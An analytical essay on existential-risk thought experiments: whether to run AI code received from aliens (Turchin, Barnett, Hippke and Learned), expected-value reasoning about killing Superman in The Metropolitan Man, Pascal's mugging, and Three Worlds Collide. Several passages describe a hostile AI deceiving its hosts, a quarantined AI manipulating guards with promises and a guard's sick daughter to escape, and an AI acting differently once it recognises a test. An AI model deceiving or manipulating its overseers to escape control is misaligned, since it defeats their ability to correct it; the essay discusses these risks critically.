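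The objection to analogy goes a little too far, because a reversal can also test whether someone is being consistent. Suppose a sceptic says that language models will never be dangerous because they make mistakes in arithmetic. Trapaucius says the same about humans, and he is wrong. The sceptic now has to name a relevant difference between humans and language models, and may well find one. This argument doesn't rely on an invented fact, because the premise about humans is true and the story only presents it from an unfamiliar angle. Reversal works less well for arguments about motives. Human history shows that a process which selects for one thing can produce minds that want another, but natural selection and AI training differ in many ways, and we cannot tell from one example which differences matter.

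Yudkowsky could have partly answered his critic by having Klurl worry about a dozen planets and find only slime on eleven of them. He would still have invented the proportion, but readers could have seen it and argued about it.

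## Whether to read a message from the stars

In *That Alien Message*, somebody puts the signal from the stars on the internet despite warnings. This does no harm, because the senders are less clever than the people reading it. Other writers have considered cleverer senders. In their scenario, astronomers pick up a signal that may hold the knowledge of a much older civilisation, or a program that destroys whoever runs it. They cannot question the senders, who may be millions of light years away. They can study the message, but if it is a program, they are in the position of Bostrom's sparrows, because only running it will show everything it does.

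The plot is older than the rationalist community. The Russian researcher Alexey Turchin, in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI* (the search for extraterrestrial intelligence), traces it to Fred Hoyle's *A for Andromeda*, a British television serial of 1961. Hoyle's astronomers receive the design of a computer and a program to run on it. The computer works out a genetic code from which a young woman, Andromeda, is created, and she and the machine develop new technology for the military. People suspect the aliens' motives at first, but they want the technology more. Eventually the main characters see that the computer is acting against humanity and destroy it, and Andromeda dies.

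Hoyle assumed that the message is hostile and that people who notice in time can still smash the machine. Turchin treats the first as a possibility but rejects the second, because he expects a strong AI to deceive people as easily as an adult deceives a child. In Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, the characters go ahead with an alien design because its senders could surely find simpler ways to destroy life on Earth. Turchin answers in an earlier version of his paper, *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search*, that the simpler ways work only at close range. A fleet travelling at half the speed of light from a galaxy 100 million light years away would arrive 100 million years after a signal sent on the same day.

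### From a plot to a method

Turchin had forerunners outside fiction too. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec described a program from space that wins over its hosts with promises, copies itself, then destroys the hosts and uses their planet to transmit itself onward. Later Richard Carrigan worried that a signal might infect computers directly, since volunteers around the world were running unfiltered radio data through the program SETI@home. Programmers objected that computers keep data apart from programs, and that nobody can write a virus for a machine whose languages they have never seen. Turchin also found direct infection implausible, so in his version people translate the program and run it themselves.

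The attack begins with a beacon, perhaps a star that dims in an obviously artificial way. A weaker radio source near it repeats a long string of binary digits. The digits encode pictures line by line, as early television did, with a fixed marker at the end of each line. Some pictures show a radio component beside a symbol for it, since anyone who can receive the signal must know what a transistor is. The senders use those symbols to draw the circuit of a very simple computer. A simple computer is enough because a Turing machine, a minimal mathematical model of a computer, can run any program if it has enough time and memory, and people could simulate one on modern hardware at trillions of steps a second. The program for this computer follows the circuit diagram in the message.

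Turchin's claim that there is "no doubt that the pictures will be recognized" looks too confident. *Beyond the Beacon* (Garrett, 2026) describes a rehearsal called A Sign in Space, in which organisers transmitted a simulated alien message and invited the public to decode it. Thousands of people took part and extracted the signal within days, but they needed another year to find the picture inside it, a diagram of amino acids, even though the message came from other humans.

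An AI's size could also make it difficult to send. At Turchin's figure of 100 bits a second, a year of signal carries about 400 megabytes. An AI with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take some 2,500 years to arrive. Turchin assumes a much smaller "seed AI", Yudkowsky's term for a minimal program that can improve itself, and suggests it might need only hundreds of kilobytes. He cites the human baby, whose genome contains perhaps 15 megabytes of information for the brain. But a baby also needs years of experience, and a small seed AI would need a lot of training and computing power on Earth, which makes it harder for one curious person to start it at home.

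People would need a reason to run the program, so Turchin lists several baits. The senders might offer cures and cheap energy, promise one group of recipients power over the others, or warn of an enemy and invite humanity into a Galactic Alliance that requires a certain installation. But he thinks the number of recipients matters more than the bait. If tens of thousands of people have the code, someone will run it out of curiosity. If one country has it, the others will hurry to point telescopes at the same spot, and they will take its promise not to run the program as proof that it already has an advantage.

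Turchin's most original argument concerns how common such messages would be. A healthy civilisation spends almost nothing on calling strangers; he puts Earth's share at about one hundred-millionth of its resources. An AI that exists to spread by radio would spend a large part of everything it had. If a fraction *f* of civilisations is infected, and each infected one sends *s* times as much as a healthy one, the chance that a given signal comes from an infected one is

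fs / (fs + 1 − f)

If there is one infected civilisation for every ten million healthy ones, and *s* is ten million, the chance is about one half. This is a good reason not to judge messages by how nice the typical alien is. But *s* is a guess, and *f* could be zero, in which case *s* makes no difference. Turchin also admits that natural selection among signals should have produced many strong ones from many sources, but astronomers have found none. In the earlier version he suspected that we are alone in the visible universe, and in the later one he concludes that the risk may be minor.

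### An animated story and its invisible aliens

The animated story *Could a Single Alien Message Destroy Us?* (2022) dramatizes the idea in a few minutes. Astronomers decode a message and find instructions for a device, but no explanation of what it does. They publish the instructions and notify the United Nations, and engineers everywhere race to build the device. It turns out to be an antimatter bomb that anyone can make from household materials, with the force of more than a thousand hydrogen bombs. Some people propose censorship, but the instructions are already everywhere, and sooner or later somebody will build the bomb.

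The narrator immediately calls the story unrealistic, and it is. Antimatter has to be manufactured, and making enough for a thousand one-megaton explosions would take at least a quarter of the electricity the United States uses in a year. The script therefore doesn't present the bomb as evidence. The story only illustrates that nobody can take back what has been published, and the essay that follows it presents instructions for a malicious AI as the more realistic danger. Matthew Barnett, who drafted the script, had set out the case at length in an analysis on LessWrong earlier that year.

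Barnett mainly added a theory of who might be sending the message. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) starts from the idea that life must pass several very unlikely steps to reach our level. With *n* such steps, the chance of finishing them all within a time *T* grows as *T* to the power *n*. If there are six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance. Since many stars will last far longer than the Sun, nearly all civilisations ought to appear long after ours, and humanity looks strangely early.

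Hanson and colleagues explain this with "grabby" aliens. These are civilisations that all expand at the same speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and prevent anyone like us from arising inside it. They last until another such civilisation displaces them. No new civilisation can appear once they have filled the universe, so any young civilisation that sees an empty sky must be early. The model's three parameters are how often grabby civilisations are born, how fast they expand, and the power *n*. Fitted to what we know, the model implies that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe and that we might meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

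An expanding civilisation's signals travel faster than its ships, so it is surrounded by a shell of space that only its signals have reached. If the civilisation expands at a fraction *v* of the speed of light and has been transmitting since it set out, the shell makes up 1 − *v*³ of the volume its signals have reached.

| Expansion speed, as a share of light speed | Share of the signalled volume that ships have not reached |
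|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 48.8% |
| 90% | 27.1% |
| 99% | 3.0% |

Anyone in the shell can receive a message, and grabby aliens who fear future rivals have a motive to send a deadly one. The risk depends on how fast the aliens' ships travel, because the shell gets thinner as they approach light speed. Barnett cites calculations by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that a fusion rocket could reach 80% of light speed and that ships launched from coilguns could reach 99%, which would nearly eliminate the shell. He adds that some thoughtful people doubt such speeds are possible.

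The empty sky causes more trouble. Someone inside a shell should see the aliens' territory, which on Barnett's reading of the model would look larger than the full moon. The script supposes that grabby aliens leave traces too subtle for our instruments, and claims that the basics of the theory survive. Hanson and colleagues consider this variant, but they infer that the aliens expand very fast from the fact that we do not see them. If we could not have seen them anyway, one of the three parameters loses its evidence, and a much broader range of alien distributions becomes possible, as Moore (2022) notes in a review of the model. The change happens to permit slower expansion, and so a thicker shell and more danger. That doesn't make the change wrong, but it means the model supports the story much less than the script suggests.

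Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, also objected that grabby aliens who wanted our attention could send a signal that nobody in the observable universe would miss, yet we have received nothing. Barnett replied that a careful attacker might want only certain listeners. If Karl Jansky, who detected the first radio waves from space in 1932, had picked up the code for an AI, people would have had decades to study it before any machine could run it. The attacker would do better to send a faint signal that only a civilisation with modern computers would notice. Barnett conceded that this is hard to believe. The aliens must now be near, inconspicuous, fairly slow, hostile and selective about their audience, and by the conjunction rule, each added condition makes the whole scenario less likely.

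### One or two chances in a thousand

Barnett was about 99% sure that at least one of the objections makes the risk minimal. If all of them fail, he thought there was a 10 to 20% chance that SETI would directly cause human extinction in the next thousand years. Multiplying that by the 1% chance that they all fail gives an overall risk of 0.1 to 0.2%, an estimate he called "highly non-robust".

That result depends heavily on the 1%. Somebody who was 99.9% sure of the objections would get a risk ten times smaller, and Barnett's analysis gives no basis for choosing between 99% and 99.9%. But the estimate does show that he attributes our safety mainly to the aliens' absence or speed, and hardly at all to human caution.

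One critic thought the danger was trillionths of a percent and offered a chain of rough guesses, each conditional on the ones before. For a message aimed specifically at humanity, the critic gave a 1% chance that the aliens could write code we could parse, 10% that it would suit our computers, 1% that it would arrive intact, 1% that someone would have enough computing power, and 10% that nobody would stop in time. Those guesses multiply to one in 100 million, far more than trillionths of a percent. Two of them also assume that the aliens must write for our machines without help, but Turchin designed his attack so that they wouldn't have to.

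The same assumption lay behind another exchange, in which a reader found it unfair to single out SETI, since any astronomer might receive a lethal signal. The reader suggested that someone could enter the spectrum of a gamma-ray burst into an office computer, and the numbers might turn out to be an AI's source code, which would start itself and escape. Another reader called this a burdensome detail, one more event that the story needs. To get astronomers to run code unknowingly, the senders would have to exploit a bug in a machine they had never examined. It would be many orders of magnitude easier to write a program that harmed a civilisation that chose to run it. The objection refutes Carrigan's original fear, but the same reader thought somebody would almost certainly run a file on the internet if people knew it was alien source code.

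### When a species in danger should read

The animated story's narrator argues that even if 90% of alien civilisations were friendly, the other 10% might be bad enough that we should stop listening until we have grown up. A commenter accepted the 10% figure but doubted the conclusion, arguing that humanity is already in danger from its own AI and that a friendly message might save it.

Let *r* be the existing risk of doom, *p* the chance that the message kills, and *h* the chance that a harmless message removes the existing risk. Then

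Survival if nobody reads it = 1 − r

Survival if somebody reads it = (1 − p)(1 − r + rh)

Reading is better when the second is larger, which happens when

h > p(1 − r) / [r(1 − p)]

With the commenter's *p* of 10% and an existing risk of 20%, leaving the message unread gives an 80% chance of survival. Reading it improves on that only if *h* exceeds about 44%. The threshold changes quickly with the existing risk.

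| Existing risk *r* | How large *h* must be, if *p* is 10% |
|---|---|
| 5% | Reading never pays |
| 10% | 100%, just to break even |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

Reading the message can be worthwhile only if *p* is smaller than *r*, whatever the other numbers are, just as a cure makes sense only if it is less likely to kill the patient than the disease is.

Turchin considers an extreme case in which 99% of young civilisations die out and a message is equally likely to kill us or save us. Downloading it would then raise our chance of survival from 1% to 50%. He also argues that receiving an attack would itself be evidence that most young civilisations die out, because if they usually survived, they would spread and soon leave no unsuspecting newcomers for an attacker to catch. Recognising the message as an attack would therefore strengthen the case for opening it.

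The commenter's argument is valid, but 44% is a high threshold. A greeting, a star map or a history of another world could be harmless and still have an *h* near zero. To remove the danger from AI, the message would have to contain a way to make AI safe, or a safe AI, and people would have to recognize it and use it correctly. The numbers are also linked. If building a safe AI is very hard, *r* is high and we need help most, but a message is also more likely to be poisonous, because most of the civilisations that tried before us probably failed too and their unsafe machines are now doing the sending.

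A species can also wait before reading the message. Suppose the 20% risk is spread evenly over twenty years, and *h* is 50%. Reading at once gives a survival chance of 81%. A year's delay lowers that chance only slightly, because the message can still remove 19 of the 20 percentage points, and the delay is worthwhile if a year of study brings *p* down from 10% to below about 9.5%. Unless catastrophe is very close, a species inclined to read should normally study the message first. This assumes that one party holds the message and can keep everyone else from running it.

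### Who gets to decide

No single party could control who receives the message. A radio signal reaches half the planet at once, and Turchin estimates that a private dish one to three metres across could record a strong one. If 10,000 people have the program and each has a one in a thousand chance of running it, the chance that nobody does is about one in 20,000. The first observatory to publish the message would therefore be deciding for everyone, because someone would almost certainly run the program.

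The animated story contrasts a committee that debates whether to release the message or lock it away for some decades with immediate release of everything, which it attributes to the SETI Institute. That attribution is a little unfair to the astronomers, whose rules come from the International Academy of Astronautics. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) includes a late draft of the current version. Under that draft, discoverers first have to confirm the signal, ideally with other facilities and instruments, and need not disclose their work until they have. They are supposed to use this time to check that the signal is alien, but nobody has to check that it is safe. Once they are sure, they should report to the public and the United Nations, including "any detected information content". The academy adopted its update in June 2026. According to *SETI Panel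 Revises Recommendations for Dealing With 'Disclosure Day'* (Boyle, 2026), the academy also asks that nobody reply before international consultations.

Michael Garrett, who chairs the academy's SETI committee and led the group that wrote the update, has since considered the harder case of a signal with usable content. He agrees that release is irreversible and that people may have to decide before they understand the signal, but he thinks secrecy is riskier than disclosure. Other observatories must know where to point before they can confirm anything. By the time anyone recognizes that a signal is more than a simple beacon, the data will probably already be public. Governments and companies are not parties to the rules, and a company with its own antennas and AI could decode a signal without telling anyone. Astronomers can, however, keep the open record good enough to expose false claims.

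Turchin wants nearly the opposite. He would keep the signal's origin and content within a small group, forbid anyone to follow its instructions, jam the signal with a satellite, and if possible postpone SETI until humanity has its own AI to act as an antivirus. But secrecy is weak even in his own scenario, because a leak that one country has a message would be enough to start the race he fears. A review before release would help only in the narrow case where the discoverers found something alarming while few others knew where to look, but it would take little effort and the rules could provide for one.

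Garrett also describes a danger that exists even if the senders are not hostile. An AI trained on human languages and pictures may produce a fluent, coherent translation of a signal that is completely wrong, and people in a hurry to be first may act on it. Pressure to publish a decoding quickly increases this risk, and keeping the raw data secret would leave fewer people able to catch the error.

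### What a quarantine can do

If a government did hold the only copy, it could try to read the message in isolation. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, argue that isolation can never be certain to work. A simple picture is fairly safe, because analysts can print it and study it on paper, where it can do harm only through what it means. But if the senders compressed a long message, the instructions for unpacking it are a program, and analysts would have to run it on a computer because nobody can carry out billions of steps by hand.

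Hippke and Learned then imagine the strictest prison they can, a computer on the Moon with fusion bombs beside it. The message contains an AI that introduces itself as a friend with a galactic library. It offers a cure for cancer and asks for 10% more computing power in return. It learns that a guard's daughter is ill. The public finds out about the AI, and a movement forms to free it. Since there is some chance of escape in every period, they conclude that the AI will eventually get out.

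That holds only if the experiment goes on forever. If the AI has a 1% chance of escaping each year, it has a 63% chance of escaping within a century, but someone who asks a few questions and sets off the bombs after a year runs only a 1% risk. A better objection to the Moon prison is that it lowers *h* along with *p*. A prison that lets nothing out is safe but useless, and any channel that lets out an answer that could help humanity can also let out one designed to trick it. If the cure for cancer is a blueprint for tiny machines that nobody understands, quarantine has only postponed the original question. The captors in *That Alien Message* fail at the same point, when they mix the vials.

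Quarantine works better for the parts of a message that people can check for themselves. A mathematical proof is valid whoever sent it, and people may be able to understand a reactor design piece by piece. But such material may help a species facing disaster less than a working superintelligence would.

Despite their paper's gloomy title, Hippke and Learned think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large, and they "strongly encourage" people to read. The formula supports this if *p* is as small as they believe. With *p* at 0.1% and an existing risk of 20%, reading is the better choice once *h* exceeds 0.4%. But they offer no argument for such a small *p*, and Turchin's point about infected senders is a reason to doubt it.

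### Warning the neighbours

All these writers make humanity the receiver. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, a proposal posted on LessWrong, considers the possibility that Earth becomes the attacker. It argues that an unsafe superintelligence built here would try to spread quickly, and would use radio because signals travel faster than ships. While people still control the transmitters, it says, they should warn aliens not to run or build anything Earth sends until they have somehow verified that no malicious AI is in charge.

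The warning could give aliens more time before our AI reaches them. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away. If its inhabitants refuse to read our AI's signal, the AI must send ships, and at 90% of light speed those arrive some 280,000 years after the warning. According to the proposal, the warning could also benefit humanity. An AI that expects slower expansion has slightly less to gain from seizing the Earth. The message could ask aliens to treat an AI better if it has treated its creators well, which would give even an unsafe AI a reason to keep people alive. Aliens already watching us might also think better of a species that warned them.

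Commenters objected that the warning would help few aliens. To benefit, aliens must be able to decode it but not yet have worked it out themselves or built an AI. If civilizations take a couple of centuries to get from radio to superintelligence, hardly any will be at that stage when the message arrives. The rest will find the warning useless or learn from it that artificial minds are possible. The reply was that the benefit would be enormous and the cost tiny, but the same reasoning would justify sending almost any message to anyone. One commenter also asked several times how much power and how large a receiver it would take to reach Andromeda, but got no calculation.

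The proposal's warning not to trust messages from Earth is itself a message from Earth, but recipients can follow it without trusting the sender, because declining to run a program cannot infect them. They lose only whatever good a later, honest message from Earth might have done, which the proposal counts as a drawback. Turchin pointed out a more harmful case, in which a false warning against some experiment deprives a young civilisation of a technology it needs.

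The astronomers' new rules wouldn't stop anyone from sending the warning either. Douglas Vakoch, who runs an organisation that wants to message aliens, pointed out to Boyle that the rules don't cover messages sent before a detection. One supporter of the plan thought it could go ahead without general agreement, perhaps from a private transmitter, and that reaching agreement through discussion would take years.

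## The Metropolitan Man and killing on a small chance of catastrophe

Alexander Wales's novel *The Metropolitan Man* (2014) is set in 1934, when Superman, an alien, is already on Earth and rescuing people. The industrialist Lex Luthor asks whether letting him live is too great a risk for humanity.

Wales published the novel online between May and July 2014, in 13 chapters and about 80,000 words. His Superman can fly, see through walls and hear cries for help from as far away as China, and ordinary weapons don't hurt him. There are no other superheroes, and Luthor worries that nobody could stop Superman if he went rogue. According to TV Tropes' *The Metropolitan Man*, a reader-written guide to the story, Luthor argues that if the odds of Superman killing everyone are a thousand to one, "that's an average of two million dead". That is a thousandth of 2 billion, roughly the world's population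 when the story is set. TV Tropes' *Lex Luthor* describes a DC comic from 2005 in which Luthor already opposes Superman as a threat to humanity.

### How Luthor studies him

Superman might be watching or listening at any moment, so Luthor poses as his biggest supporter and investigates in secret. He notices that sightings are rarer during working hours, which suggests that Superman has a job and therefore a second identity. By comparing photographs, he works out that Superman is the reporter Clark Kent. He also learns that lead blocks Superman's vision, although no known physics explains why only lead does.

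To get closer, Luthor builds an orphanage, partly as a pretext for talking to Lois Lane, a journalist who knows Superman. He asks her for small details about Superman that she hadn't thought worth printing. She says she can't be bought, so he offers to get a vote on the Equal Rights Amendment, which has been stuck in Congress for a decade. She glances at the ceiling as they talk, and Luthor is pleased to meet someone else who understands that no conversation is private. She later spies for Luthor because Superman frightens her.

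Luthor learns a good deal from this research about how to kill Superman but much less about whether he should. His main evidence of a hidden purpose is that Superman looks like a handsome human, which Luthor would not expect of an alien. He turns out to be right about the biology. The real Kryptonians resembled a cross between a spider and an eel, and their ship built Superman after scanning Earth. But a ship designed to make its passenger welcome would have given him the same human form as one designed to infiltrate humanity, so his appearance is weak evidence of danger.

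Superman's conduct is better evidence, and it is mixed. A crime boss, Willie Calhoun, keeps trying to provoke him into killing someone, and one of those schemes kills several children. When a court acquits Calhoun yet again, Superman kills him. The killing shows that Superman can break, but Calhoun's test helped cause it. Luthor tries to stop Calhoun's campaign, then does something worse by arranging the death of Superman's mother, Martha Kent. Superman imprisons her killer, Floyd Lawton, in a makeshift jail.

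At the end, Superman offers to work with Luthor for the good of humanity, and Luthor takes the opportunity to kill him. Lois confronts Luthor over crimes that have killed hundreds of people, but she has no proof, and he goes on to exploit Superman's technology. Lawton is still in his cell, where he will die slowly because only Superman brought him food and water.

### The simple sum

Luthor is comparing expected values. Let *p* be the chance that Superman eventually kills everyone, *N* the number of people alive, and *S* the number he would otherwise save. Then

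Expected deaths if he lives = p × N

Expected deaths if Luthor kills him = S

and killing him breaks even when *p* = *S*/*N*. The values of *S* below are illustrative, and *N* is 2 billion.

| Lives Superman would save | Chance of catastrophe at which killing him breaks even |
|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000 |
| 2 million | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 20 million | 1% |
| 200 million | 10% |

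At Luthor's odds, Superman would have to save 2 million people to be worth the risk, or about 110 a day for fifty years. He might manage that by working full time on famine and disease, though perhaps not by foiling bank robberies. A Goodreads reviewer of *The Metropolitan Man* suggested directing his efforts so that the lives saved exceed the expected loss. Wales explored a similar idea in another story, *A Common Sense Guide to Doing the Most Good*, in which a young Superman uses his powers to earn money for charity.

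If Superman means his final offer, *S* goes up a great deal, and Luthor ought to recalculate before acting. A reviewer on TV Tropes thought the offer entirely reasonable by Luthor's own standards, and pointed out that Luthor himself comes to see this after Lois raises it.

### Batman's one percent

In the film *Batman v Superman* (2016), Batman makes a cruder version of the argument. He tells his butler that if there is even a one percent chance that Superman is an enemy, "we have to take it as an absolute certainty" and destroy him. The pop-culture site Overthinking It traces the line to Dick Cheney, the former US vice president, who said much the same about a one percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon.

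Luthor multiplies the harm by its probability, while Batman treats a small chance as a certainty. With 7 billion people at stake, a 1% chance of extinction means 70 million expected deaths, and certain extinction means 7 billion. Although both figures are enormous, the difference matters when the remedy is also dangerous, because someone already certain of doom has nothing to lose from a plan that will probably fail.

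In *Why Batman is a Lousy Utilitarian* (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan gave Batman three replies, ranked from weakest to strongest. Caplan doesn't think anyone should be a utilitarian, someone who judges acts by the total good they do, but he answered Batman on utilitarian terms. The cost of the fight is a weak objection, because even $7 billion would save only about 1,000 lives if spent elsewhere, by the usual estimates of what governments should pay to save a life.

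Caplan next replies that Superman may also save the world, and that a 1.1% chance of this would outweigh a 1% chance that he destroys it. In the film, he proves useful almost at once, when a monster called Doomsday appears. If *q* is the chance that he prevents an extinction, the break-even point in the formula rises from *S*/*N* to about *q* + *S*/*N*. Wales's world has no such monsters, which lowers *q*, although real people built nuclear weapons eleven years after the story begins.

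Caplan's strongest reply is that the likeliest reason for someone as nice as Superman to attack humanity is that humanity attacked him first.

### When the attempt can fail

Some illustrative numbers show how much this matters. Suppose Superman poses a 1% risk if everyone leaves him alone, but a 50% risk if somebody tries to kill him and fails. If the attempt fails with probability *f*, and success removes the danger, then

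Risk if left alone = 1%

Risk if someone tries to kill him = f × 50%

The attempt lowers the total risk only if *f* is below 2%. The smaller the original danger, the more reliable the plan has to be. If the danger is one in a thousand, as Luthor puts it, the plan may fail no more than once in 500 tries. Counting the people Superman would have gone on to save would make that limit even stricter.

Luthor's plan probably didn't meet that standard. A reader quoted on Fanlore's page on *The Metropolitan Man* thought Luthor won by being very lucky, and that a million things could have gone differently. If so, the plan's success doesn't make it a good bet. The 50% is only a guess, and Superman's offer to cooperate suggests that he was less vengeful than that. But the offer also suggests that the risk of leaving him alone was small. Only the ratio of the two risks matters here, so a gentler Superman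 doesn't necessarily make the attempt wiser.

Luthor could study Superman further before deciding, at the risk of alerting him. Suppose his current plan would fail 5% of the time. That gives a 2.5% risk of catastrophe, so he should leave Superman alone. A secret study might find a weakness that cuts the failure rate to 0.5%, and the risk to 0.25%. If Superman discovers the study, however, the risk goes up to 10% and Luthor dare not try anything. With *d* as the chance of discovery, the study is worthwhile when

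10% × d + 0.25% × (1 − d) < 1%

which means that *d* must be below about 7.7%. A study of Superman's character could also pay for itself by showing that he is safer than Luthor thinks, but only if Luthor is prepared to accept that answer. Arranging the death of Superman's mother suggests otherwise. One Goodreads reviewer wondered whether an ordinary life is what anchors Superman to humanity. If it is, Luthor was increasing the risk he claimed to be fighting.

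Another option lies between killing Superman and trusting him. A comment on the Overthinking It essay notes that Batman in the comics obtains a means of killing Superman and keeps it in reserve. If the weapon would stop a rogue Superman seven times out of ten, the 1% risk drops to 0.3%, and he carries on saving people. Killing him at once would then lower the risk further only if that attempt failed less than 0.6% of the time. Superman is fast, though, and might kill whoever holds the weapon before they can use it. The weapon must also stay secret for decades, though a lead box would help hide it.

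### Pascal's mugging

All these calculations depend on *p*, which Luthor has no good way to estimate. Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with rationalists, argues that someone who claims a one in a million chance of being wrong expects to make only one mistake in a million statements of that kind. By the same reasoning, to call Superman safe enough at a threshold of 1 in 4,000, Luthor must believe that he could spare 4,000 such beings and expect at most one catastrophe. He has met only one such being, so he has little evidence for that belief, and no better evidence for his own figure of one in a thousand.

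The exact probability matters even when the stakes are this high. Overthinking It compares Batman's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God however small the chance that he exists. But some other god might punish believers with an infinite loss, and with infinities on both sides, the calculation no longer gives an answer. Batman's reasoning has the same problem if losing Superman could also doom the world.

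Finite numbers cause a similar problem, which Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging in 2007. A stranger threatens to use magic to kill a quintillion (10¹⁸) people unless his victim gives him five dollars. The victim thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) that the threat is real. Multiplying the two gives 1,000 expected deaths, so it seems the victim should pay. If the victim thinks the chance is smaller, the stranger can name a larger number. Unless the probability falls at least as fast as the threat grows, the least believable threats end up determining every decision.

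Hanson suggested that the probability does fall that fast, because in a world with a quintillion potential victims, hardly anyone can be the one person who decides their fate. That justifies refusing the mugger, but it also means somebody who really was in such a position would need an extraordinary amount of evidence to believe it. Another answer is to cap how bad any outcome can be, though near the cap, doubling the number of deaths makes almost no difference. People could also ignore any probability below some cut-off. But a danger that is negligible on any one day may be serious over a lifetime, so whether they ignored it would depend on the length of time they considered.

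Luthor's argument as he states it is not a Pascal's mugging, because one in a thousand is a small chance but not an absurd one. Engineers design large dams to survive floods rarer than that. The argument becomes more like a mugging if he counts future generations. With 2 trillion future people at stake instead of 2 billion living ones, and *S* still at 500,000, killing Superman breaks even at one chance in 4 million. No amount of good behaviour could show that Superman is safer than that. But Luthor also couldn't rule out a one in 4 million chance that Superman would one day save all those people, so the larger number makes his case look overwhelming without making it any stronger. In a later story by the writer Gwern Branwen, an AI makes a similar wager.

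Whether concern about AI is a Pascal's mugging, as sceptics sometimes say, depends on the probability of catastrophe. According to ScienceAlert, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of extinction from an AI with the wrong goals at one in ten. The article's writer would put it much lower, and notes that such estimates are subjective because there is so little evidence to correct them. That is a good reason to doubt Ord's figure, but even a one in a hundred chance of extinction would be too large to count as a Pascal's mugging.

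### Is Superman an AI?

Wales's summary of the novel calls Luthor the "villain protagonist" and describes him coming to grips with "the arrival of an alien god". The summary doesn't mention AI. Readers draw that comparison, including a Goodreads reviewer who in 2025 saw Superman as a stand-in for anything powerful and hard to understand. The audiobook's producer, answering a listener on the HPMOR Podcast site, thought the story was about the ethics of godlike power, including how to weigh the risk of genocide against Superman's benefits and the drawbacks of a covert campaign. Readers disagree about Luthor. The TV Tropes reviewer complained that Wales seems to approve of him, which doesn't fit well with Wales calling him a villain, and someone replied that Luthor's talk of risk is a rationalization for hating Superman.

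The comparison with AI works best for the imbalance of power. A commenter in MetaFilter's *The Metropolitan Man* thread (2023) observed that Wales's Superman is trying to be the best person he can, but is still a threat because he is so much more powerful than everyone else. People might face the same problem with a superintelligence that had treated them well so far. Superman's origin also resembles the way companies train language models on human writing, since a machine built him from scans of human civilisation. This is presumably a coincidence, as Wales was writing in 2014.

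Good behaviour should reassure Luthor more than it should reassure an AI company, though. Superman could have conquered the Earth on his first day and had nothing to gain by waiting, so his restraint is evidence about his character. A weak AI has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are, because people can still switch it off.

In other respects the company is much better placed than Luthor. Superman arrives complete, and Luthor can't run him again under different conditions or alter his motives. Developers can test an AI, retrain it, or decide not to build it. They can also run many copies. If 12,000 independent trials produced no disaster, the developers could be about 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 4,000 per trial. In practice the trials would not be fully independent, because copies share the same flaws. An AI that recognises a test may also behave differently outside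 it.

Deciding not to build an AI also avoids the worst parts of Luthor's choice. It kills nobody, and there is nobody to retaliate, so the 2% limit on failure doesn't apply. People would still lose whatever good the AI might have done, and another company might build one instead. Developers would face a choice more like Luthor's once a powerful AI is running in many places and can resist, which is a reason to do the testing before then.

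## Three Worlds Collide and acting on what may be a misunderstanding

Unlike Luthor, who could talk to Superman in English, the spaceship crew in Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) can communicate with the two alien species they meet only through translation programs. After about a day of contact, they have to decide what to do about the aliens, and one of their options would kill 15 billion people.

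Yudkowsky published *Three Worlds Collide* in eight chapters on Overcoming Bias. The story is set centuries from now. AI never worked, and people cross space by "starlines", wormholes that open near stars. The starlines lead so far away that no star at the other end is visible from Earth, and if a star explodes, its starlines close permanently. The *Impossible Possible World*, a research ship from the colony of Huygens, takes a starline to observe a nova and finds two other ships there for the same purpose.

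One ship belongs to the Babyeaters, crystal creatures who may have a hundred children and eat all but one. In the evolutionary history Yudkowsky gives them, their ancestors kept a tribe's young in a single pen. Each parent gained by adding more children to it, but the tribe couldn't feed them all, so the adults ate most of them and punished any parent who spared their own. Honour and friendship grew out of the emotions behind this practice, and the Babyeater word for "good" now literally means to eat children. The species has the technology to bear one child at a time but refuses to use it. The children can talk, and they scream as their parents eat them. Their brains keep working for about a month in the parent's stomach.

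The ship's pilot wants to open fire, then fetch an army and rescue the children. Akon, the ship's commander, refuses because the Babyeaters have left their shields down. He sees the meeting as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. The Confessor, an officer who guards the crew's sanity and has sworn never to lead, stops the quarrel because the pilot can't say what he would do with the Babyeaters afterwards.

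The other ship belongs to the Superhappies. They store thoughts and genes in one system, so they talk by having sex. They have removed pain from their lives, and they feel the pain of others as if it were their own. The crew estimate that the Superhappies think 15 to 30 times as fast as people, and nobody aboard could stop them from doing as they liked. The Superhappies are as horrified that people let children feel pain as the crew are by the Babyeaters.

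### The offer and the exploding star

In the fifth chapter, *Three Worlds Decide*, the Superhappies' spokeswoman, Lady 3rd, proposes that all three species change what they want until they can live together. The Babyeaters would alter their young to become conscious only after the age at which their parents eat them. In return, humans and Superhappies would have extra infants and eat most of them before they become conscious. Humans and Babyeaters would give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. The Superhappies would learn to want more complicated pleasures, make art that people enjoy and acquire a sense of humour. Lady 3rd expects the Babyeaters to refuse, in which case her people will change them by force. The crew's expert on aliens doubts that humans would be allowed to refuse either.

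Then the ship's engineer reports that human physicists falsified a constant to hide the fact that any ship with a medium-sized stardrive can make a star explode. He found this out by comparing the Babyeaters' physics with ours.

| Choice | The rest of humanity | The Babyeaters' children | Who dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the offer | Changed | Saved | Nobody, under the terms |
| Destroy the star where the ships met | Unchanged | Eaten, as before | The crew |
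| Go home and destroy Huygens's star | Unchanged | Saved by the Superhappies | 15 billion people |

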